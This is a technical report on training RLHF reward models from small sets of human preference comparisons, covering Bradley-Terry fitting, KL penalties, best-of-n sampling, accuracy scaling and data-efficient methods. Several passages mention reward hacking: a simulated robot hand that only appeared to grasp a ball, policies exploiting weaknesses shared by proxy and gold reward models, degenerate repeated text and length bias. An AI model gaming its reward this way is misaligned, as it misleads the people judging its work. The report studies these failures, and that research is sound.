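# Aligning a language model with a reward model trained on a small set of human preferences

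## What a preference comparison is and how a reward model reuses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a good summary or a helpful reply. It starts from preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks one answer as better. Researchers fit a second network, the reward model, to a collection of these judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

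Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because paying people to score every answer would be too expensive. In each training episode, the policy writes an answer, receives a score and shifts slightly towards answers that scored well, and training takes a great many episodes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a summariser at OpenAI for one million episodes. At half a minute per summary, human judges would have needed more than 8,000 hours to score a single run. The team instead collected 64,832 comparisons over the whole project and used reward models fitted to that data to supply the scores. Even comparisons are expensive to buy in bulk. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, counts a contract of about $500,000 among the smaller ones.

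### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Stiennon and colleagues print a randomly chosen comparison between two summaries of a Reddit post. The post is by a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas that resist almost every treatment. Only a product called Comfortis has worked, and the writer worries about its side effects. One model wrote both summaries, which had to be shorter than 48 tokens (word pieces). According to summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the writer wants something lasting that will not harm the dogs. According to summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the writer wants to hear from other owners. Both are partly wrong, since Comfortis did work, but the labeller still has to choose one.

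In that project labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The training loss uses only the direction of the choice. Suppose the labeller picks B: the record is then the post, the chosen summary B and the rejected summary A. (This particular pair comes from the validation set, which the researchers kept out of training, but training pairs have the same form.)

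To build the reward model, the team copied a language model that could already summarise and added a layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights so that the post followed by B gets a higher number than the post followed by A, and does the same for tens of thousands of other pairs. The finished network can score any summary of any post, including posts no labeller read. It reuses comparisons across topics, since a judgement about fleas changes weights that later score summaries about weddings or personal finance. In the last step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy. Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate such references, the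 figure was 43%.

Each comparison is a noisy measurement. Labellers in this project agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a post about wedding-dress shopping, four chose a summary with an inaccuracy and three chose an accurate one that missed the general point. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

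A label also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the reader should check recent sources. The person comparing the replies preferred the second. That choice could reflect a preference for correct names, longer answers or caveats, and only further comparisons can distinguish between these explanations.

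### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. For a prompt x and answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

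The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives summary B a reward of 1.2 and summary A a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 labellers would choose B. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5.

Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

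In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 1.31 if the labeller chose A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has magnitude 0.27 if the choice was B and 0.73 if it was A. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change the model most, which is useful if they are correct but harmful if they are mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) limits the harm from mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, however far apart the two rewards are.

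Liu and colleagues show that when only the last layer is trained, fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, those vectors have 4,096 entries. A few hundred comparisons cannot determine that many weights by themselves, so the result depends heavily on what the language model's features already encode.

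The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute scores. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to every flea summary and nothing to the wedding summaries, and it would fit the data exactly as well. A score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.9 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. Researchers fix the zero point by convention; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

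This ambiguity is harmless for training the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the standard training objective.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

That objective has a second term besides reward. A reward model is most trustworthy on answers like the ones in its training pairs, and a policy that chases high scores soon writes other kinds of answers. Researchers therefore penalise distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

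D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from the policy π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy always gives one of them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The KL-regularised objective is to find the policy that maximises

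average r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of each nat. The problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model writes summaries A and B equally often and nothing else. With rewards of 0.2 and 1.2, the best policy writes B 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and practically always at β = 0.1. The solution also makes it plain why a bonus for the prompt changes nothing, since it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor.

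The penalty matters in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for positive sentiment without it, using an automatic classifier as the judge, and got text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The objective can also be written with a limit on the divergence in place of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) maximises the learned reward subject to a divergence of at most K nats, and examines how K should depend on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which is the practical question when M is small.

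A reward model can also improve answers with no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers matters. Stiennon and colleagues, like many later papers, give the divergence of this procedure from the original policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Divergence grows slowly while the cost of sampling grows in proportion to n.

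Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, which earlier literature had assumed it gave exactly. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2 but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. This condition usually holds for answers of a paragraph or more but can fail badly for yes-or-no questions. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4.

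In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies some or all of the comparisons, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### From simulated robots to language models

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences in simple settings, and Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, and on Qbert the agent never learned to clear the first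 level. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which have no obvious reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For the Atari games, the team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour, compared with about $25 for computing.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations, so each label ranked one continuation above three others. The loss extends Bradley-Terry from two options to four. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing policy. When the model was tuned using 5,000 labels, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88%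 of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation used up to 60,000 labels and worked less well, since the models mostly learned to copy sentences.

Policy training in these experiments ran for 2 million episodes, far more than the number of human labels. The team tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but because of this imbalance they could not get it to do both well without overfitting the labels. They trained separate networks instead.

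In this report, a small preference set has a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. The 700 robotics labels and the 900 backflip labels fall within this range, the 5,000 continuation labels are at its upper end, and the 64,832 summary comparisons are far above it.

### Gold reward models as stand-ins for people

Studying small preference sets takes many labels, because finding out how a policy's quality depends on the number of comparisons requires judging the outputs of many policies, which often differ only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labelling by using a "gold" reward model instead, and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that had trained it on human comparisons. The gold model labelled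 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' answers with the gold model to measure how much quality, by this definition, had risen or fallen.

This arrangement tests how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. In a well-known case from Christiano's project, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model cannot expose such errors, because its scores are defined as the truth. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may correlate with one another. If the proxy and gold models share a weakness, a policy that exploits it will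 look like an improvement.

The labels are also more consistent than human ones. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, whereas Stiennon's labellers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of pairs. Perfect consistency distorts the Bradley-Terry fit, which estimates the size of a reward difference from how often judges disagree, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies afterwards.

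Two older experiments give some idea of how much it matters to replace people with a synthetic judge. Christiano and colleagues ran their tasks both with people and with a synthetic judge that used the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. On most Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a synthetic set with 40% fewer labels. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on 5,000 human labels with one optimised for a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. People preferred the human-trained policy's text in 77% of cases, so the classifier evidently didn't match their judgement of positive writing. Experiments with a gold model are thus better evidence for how quality changes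 as comparisons are added than for how many comparisons people would have to supply, which is probably more than those experiments suggest.

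## How reward model accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score on comparisons kept out of training. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rises slowly with more training comparisons. In the best-known measurements, each doubling of the data added one or two percentage points. If this pattern holds for small datasets, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 helps as much as going from 32,000 to 64,000. However, few researchers have measured accuracy with so few comparisons, and one experiment found almost no learning below about 2,000.

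### The first curves, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. On that trend, discarding seven-eighths of the labels would have lowered accuracy by only about 3.3 points.

In *WebGPT*, by contrast, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that adding comparisons improved accuracy more than adding parameters. Their system answered questions by searching the web and quoting its sources, and human labellers compared pairs of its answers. The team trained reward models of 760 million to 175 billion parameters on about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and doubling the parameters added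 0.4, although the team called the trend with size noisy. Each comparison took about ten minutes because labellers checked the claims in each answer against its references, so another doubling would have taken some 2,700 hours of work.

The most explicit curve comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At Anthropic, they trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot replies. When they used only the comparisons about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

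accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm beside the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they give log 64 as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. On that reading, doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 point, close to Stiennon's figure. With base-10 logarithms it would add less than half a point. The natural-log version gives these values:

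| Reward model size | 1,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million parameters | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| 52 billion parameters | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| 100 billion parameters | 65.4% | 72.0% |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the largest model had 52 billion parameters. The right-hand column lies within the data, because the team had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons when it ran these experiments. The left-hand column is less reliable because the team took the curve from single passes through the full dataset, so the value at 1,000 describes a model early in a long run rather than one tuned to get the most from 1,000 labels. The team had also trained the models on comparisons from internet forums before using any of the crowdworkers' choices. The formula cannot hold at either extreme, since it predicts 55% accuracy from a single comparison and 100% from ten trillion.

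The pattern does not carry over to other kinds of comparison either. Bai and colleagues got less regular curves when they mixed in comparisons about harmful replies. When they trained on Stiennon's summaries, behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they offered no formula.

### A possible threshold at 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues could study small numbers of comparisons more cheaply because the gold reward model supplied their labels. They trained proxy reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data, up to 90,000 comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

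One possible explanation was that small datasets allow too few training steps. To test this, the team trained for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, and the gold score of the selected answers did not change. A single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. In this experiment, then, the models were limited by the number of distinct comparisons rather than the number of training steps.

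Large proxy reward models did not pass the threshold noticeably earlier than small ones, which is more surprising, since a larger language model should need fewer examples to learn what people like. Gao and colleagues say in a footnote that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with Bai's formula, which gives a large model 65% accuracy after 1,000 comparisons. Part of the conflict may arise because Gao and colleagues report validation loss, which can stay close to its chance value when accuracy is already useful. A model that is right 60% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, has a loss of 0.67, against 0.69 for guessing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gold scores of answers chosen with these proxies barely rose either. Bai's models had also already been trained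 on forum comparisons, whereas Gao's proxies started from ordinary language models.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a more recent paper that uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies, suggests a smoother curve. It fits the gain in gold reward with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which has no threshold. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is probably best treated as a warning based on one set of GPT-3-era models, and it would probably be higher with human labels.

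### When more comparisons do not help

All these curves show accuracy on comparisons from the same source as the reward model's training data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also tested on data from other sources. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. HH-RLHF is the dataset Bai's team released, LMSYS contains users' votes between chatbots, UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

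On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy kept rising as the training set grew. SafeRLHF gave the largest gains, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones did. But on RewardBench, a public benchmark of comparisons about chat, reasoning and safety, extra data brought no improvement for most datasets and most categories, and sometimes lowered the score. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. A small dataset on the relevant subject can therefore produce a more accurate reward model than a large dataset on another subject.

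Shen and colleagues also flipped labels at random, and concluded that reward models tolerate 30–40% of wrong labels. That conclusion is too generous for small datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but a model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would score about 55%, when guessing scores 50%. Random flips leave the better answer ahead on average, so a large dataset can compensate for them. But flipping 30% of labels shrinks the average signal in each label to 40% of its former size. Where the original choices were fairly close, recovering the same precision would take roughly six times as many comparisons, or about 6,000 instead of 1,000.

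Training only on pairs whose answers differed clearly in content often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

Newer base models show a similar pattern. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on three datasets and tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. Its accuracy was 64.8% with about 7,000 human-labelled comparisons from HelpSteer2, 65.1% with 100,000 from UltraFeedback, and 68.1% with 800,000 from a mixed public collection. That is about half a point per doubling, although the datasets differ in much more than size. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 800,000 comparisons scored 66.2%, higher than the 72-billion-parameter version trained on 7,000.

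The amount of data seemed to matter more on other tests. On pairs of answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, the large model's accuracy rose from 72.8% with the smallest dataset to 87.8% with the largest. But its accuracy at recognising the less harmful answer fell from 69.4% to 60.5%.

A small experiment in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) shows that a weak model can soon stop improving as it is trained on more comparisons. OPT-125M's average agreement with human labels rose from 60.4% when trained on a tenth of a preference dataset to 63.1% on two tenths and 65.6% on four tenths, then slipped to 64.9% on half.

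At the other extreme, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million comparisons curated by people and models together. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on them scored 82.5% on a test of picking the best of several answers, compared with 58.7% for an earlier Skywork model with the same base. The curation changed as well as the quantity. The test's labels also come mainly from GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of agreement with people.

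### Small sets with careful labels

For its HelpSteer series, NVIDIA collected fewer comparisons and put more work into each. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each of two answers to 10,681 prompts, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. It also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. Agreement on helpfulness rose to a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons and dropped pairs on which the annotators had no clear preference. A reward model trained on both the ratings and the comparisons scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the best result at the time.

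That score is probably somewhat too high. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench contains clues that reveal which answer is right. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the final result is marked differently in right and wrong answers. The team switched to harder benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with ones containing subtle errors.

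Their new dataset has 40,476 human-labelled samples, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 trained on all of it scored 78.5% on RM-Bench. The science and engineering part alone, with 4,918 samples, scored 78.4%. The multilingual part, with 8,063, did better than the whole at 82.4%, mainly because length and formatting misled that model less. The 8,857 samples about programming gave only 73.5%. Annotators had been told to reward good comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark's programming answers differ only in correctness. (All these counts include some ties, which the team left out of training.)

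So about 5,000 careful comparisons can do as well as 40,000, at least with a strong base model and on this benchmark. But a reward model with higher benchmark accuracy doesn't always train a better policy. When the NVIDIA team trained policies, a reward model that scored 79.9% on RM-Bench produced a much better chatbot, according to an automatic judge, than the one that scored 82.4%.

The number of comparisons varies widely across well-known projects. The table adds two projects that fall between the small curated sets and Skywork's millions. According to Shen and colleagues, the reward model for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, was still improving at 2.9 million examples. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), company staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts, which yields up to three comparisons per prompt.

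| Project | Preference labels | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | People |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | People |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | People |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 21,548 | People |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 162,000 | People |
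| Llama 2, 2023 | 2.9 million | Mainly people |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | 9,125 | People, several per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 | People, three to five per pair |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators*, 2025 | 150,000 rankings of three answers | People |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | 26 million | People and models |

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

Even unlimited data would not bring these reward models to 100% accuracy, because two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. The best a model can do is pick the answer that most labellers would pick, which still counts as wrong whenever the test label came from someone in the minority.

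The rate at which labellers agree gives a range for the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. In the WebGPT project, two labellers agreed on 73% of pairs. If every pair was equally contentious, 84% of labellers would favour the same answer each time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, and a perfect reward model would score 84%. If labellers were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model would score only 73%. The true limit is presumably somewhere between these two figures.

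A reward model may therefore be able to predict labellers' choices better than a single labeller can. On news summaries, Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a perfect model might have reached 67% to 79%. A reward model can do better than one labeller because it learns from many, and some of their individual quirks cancel out. Bai's team saw a hint of this when its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of test pairs and slightly more often with the largest reward model, which had learned from those same crowdworkers.

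Noisy test labels make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If each label has an 84% chance of matching the majority preference, a model that matches 65% of the labels agrees with the majority about 72% of the time. Dropping disputed pairs from a test set raises every model's score without improving the model, so accuracy on a heavily filtered set can't be compared with accuracy on raw votes.

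Recent reward models are still limited in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reached 75.3% on HH-RLHF, a few points above what Bai's formula gives for a much larger model, though the test pairs probably differed.

### What a reward model with 65% accuracy can do

A reward model that is wrong on 35 pairs out of 100 can still be useful for training a policy, because training doesn't depend on any single judgment. The same model would be nearly useless for deciding a single pair.

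If citing a source improves an answer in 60% of cases and makes it worse in the rest, a reward model with 65% accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to citations, will score the answer with the source higher in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs. The true advantage of ten points over an even split shrinks to three, which can't be distinguished from chance in a dozen pairs but can be after about 1,100. Stiennon's policy generated a million summaries in training, so even a preference this weak could have become detectable.

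The same holds for best-of-n sampling. Suppose true quality and the reward model's score both follow a bell curve across the possible answers to a prompt. An accuracy of 65% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between score and quality, and picking the highest-scoring answer yields 45% of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve. With 16 answers, a perfect judge gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality on average, and this reward model gains 0.80. At 75% accuracy, the share rises to 71%. Around 65%, each additional point of accuracy adds almost three percentage points to the share.

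Nakano et al.'s results are consistent with this. When their reward model selected one of 64 answers, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same policy 68% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the errors are random. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, it will do so in every batch, and a million episodes will train the policy to write long answers. Held-out accuracy barely distinguishes scattered errors from one consistent bias, since a model with either can score 65%.

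## Using what the language model already knows to need fewer comparisons

A language model trained on a large part of the internet already represents many qualities of an answer, such as whether it is polite or correct. The comparisons only have to determine how much each quality counts. A few hundred comparisons would be too few to teach a network those qualities from scratch.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how many weights remain to be fitted. By a standard approximation, fitting d weights to n comparisons with logistic regression adds about d/(2n) nats to the average loss on new pairs. A reward model that is right 65% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 0.65, has a loss only 0.046 nats lower than guessing. Fitting 14 weights to 500 comparisons adds about 0.014 nats, which leaves most of that gain, but 500 comparisons by themselves are far too few to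 fit 4,096 weights.

One option is to assume that few of the language model's features matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trains only the last layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using a penalty that pushes most of that layer's 2,048 weights to zero. The few remaining features predicted held-out preferences better than an unpenalised layer did. Other methods improve the features before any human labels are collected, reduce them to a short list of named features, or supplement the human labels with artificial pairs.

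### Pretraining on public votes

Public websites already contain millions of human judgements about text, so nobody has to pay people to make them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an extra training stage that uses these judgements, called preference model pretraining. The reward model trained first on millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the small target dataset. The better text in a pair might be a more popular answer, or a Wikipedia passage after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

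With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy over seven tasks for models larger than about 1 billion parameters, but it did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Only one of the tasks, Stiennon's summaries, consists of human comparisons between model outputs. The others test common sense and moral judgement against fixed answers, so the average only partly measures how well the models predict human preferences.

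Pretraining the reward model worked better when it taught the model to tell good texts from bad ones instead of ranking them. For each pair in which A was better than B, Askell and colleagues made two new pairs. The model had to score A higher when it was marked "good" than when it was marked "bad", and B higher when it was marked "bad" than when it was marked "good". Compared with learning the original ranking, this raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000. They suspect that learning a ranking gives every text a definite score, which the model must unlearn if the new task ranks texts differently.

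In the WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues scaled this up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of votes. They then fine-tuned their 72-billion-parameter model on the 7,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2. The forum training raised the model's agreement with Chatbot Arena voters from 64.8% to 66.7%, more than half the gain from fine-tuning on 800,000 pairs instead of 7,000. On mathematics pairs, it gave about a third of the gain that the larger dataset did. When the model was fine-tuned on all 800,000 pairs, the forum training added less than a point on the Arena votes and lowered the score on those mathematics pairs by 1.6 points.

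The forum that the training pairs came from mattered more than their subject. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model's preferences matched those of Arena voters 62.8% of the time after training on Stack Exchange and 55.1% after training on Reddit. Training on only Stack Exchange's mathematics board resulted in a 62.9% match.

Training on votes also teaches a reward model unwanted habits, such as favoring longer answers. Early in training, the WorldPM models picked the winning answer in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. The gap then narrowed only gradually. Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for human labels, since *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* used its 150,000 human rankings to fine-tune a reward model that was already pretrained.

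### A small head on frozen embeddings

A method that takes less compute leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher runs each prompt and answer through it, records the vector of activations at the last token (the embedding), and trains a small scoring function, called the head, on those vectors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a reason for updating only the head: the language model's representations come from vast amounts of text, whereas the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data.

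Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted such a head to 500 comparisons. Using the same labels and the same 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 model, they compared it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added inside the network.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Linear head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.7% | 56.5% |
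| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 75.3% | 85.5% |

The head is therefore a good choice when the labels are noisy, but it can fall well behind when they follow a clear pattern that the frozen features capture poorly. Galatolo and Beloucif also used a head of this kind to label 50,000 new pairs, then trained policies on them. According to an automatic judge, these policies generally beat ones trained directly on 500 or 1,000 human comparisons, but not those trained on 5,000.

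They also argue that about 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is close to the limit, because annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. But a fully trained reward model has reached 75% on this dataset. Their estimate of how far apart preferred and rejected answers lie in the activations, 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations, is also too favorable. If a gap that wide lay along a single direction, a linear head could classify at least 90% of answers correctly, so much of the gap probably comes from small differences added up over many dimensions.

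More labels do not seem to raise a linear head's accuracy much. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained one on a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model with 32,000 HH-RLHF comparisons and got 61.5% accuracy. Galatolo and Beloucif's heads reached 57–62% with 500 comparisons. Because the models differ, this is only rough evidence that a linear head learns quickly and then stops improving, probably because it can only weight what the frozen model already represents in a simple form. In Kirin's experiment, a small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, and picking the longer reply gave 51.8%.

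An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for its evaluator, but the test had always shown the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When the order was reversed, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. The 84.5% reported for a linear head was also wrong, because the test included rows derived from the head's own training pairs. Such errors are easy to make with small datasets, and very high accuracy on noisy human comparisons is a reason to check for them.

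A head's benchmark accuracy can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, using altered image captions instead of human labels. Retraining the head on checked outputs from the policy lowered its benchmark accuracy but made it better at selecting captions.

### A few named features

Researchers can also write down the qualities they think matter and use the labels only to weight them. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, chose 13, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and whether an answer is too long. A language model scores each answer on each quality, using a separate prompt every time. The team added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, standardised the scores, and fitted a logistic regression:

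P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ · (features of A − features of B)),

where λ is the list of 14 weights.

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on HH-RLHF were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. In one of Go's examples, a user asks what can be created with Java. One answer explains that Java is a language for writing applications, and the other is just "Robots". The explanation scores 0.70 higher on helpfulness, 0.99 higher on detail and 2.26 higher on factuality. Multiplying these differences by their weights and adding the results gives a reward difference of 0.83, so these three features alone predict that 70% of people would prefer the explanation. An ordinary reward model would output only a final score for each answer, without this breakdown by feature.

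To test the method, the team had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, then asked Claude 2 to compare that pick with a random answer from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the pick won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and 74% with Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model. With a standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL, it won 59% of the time. On a dataset based on forum votes, the two Flan-T5-XL models scored 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error.

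Those reward models learned from at least 10,000 comparisons. For smaller sets, Go and colleagues measured consistency instead, by training two models on separate samples of 100 to 10,000 comparisons and checking whether their scores agreed. Compositional models became consistent above about 500 comparisons, while standard ones remained inconsistent on small samples. The compositional result is roughly what the d/(2n) approximation would predict for 14 weights. But two models can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they use the same list of features and it omits something people care about.

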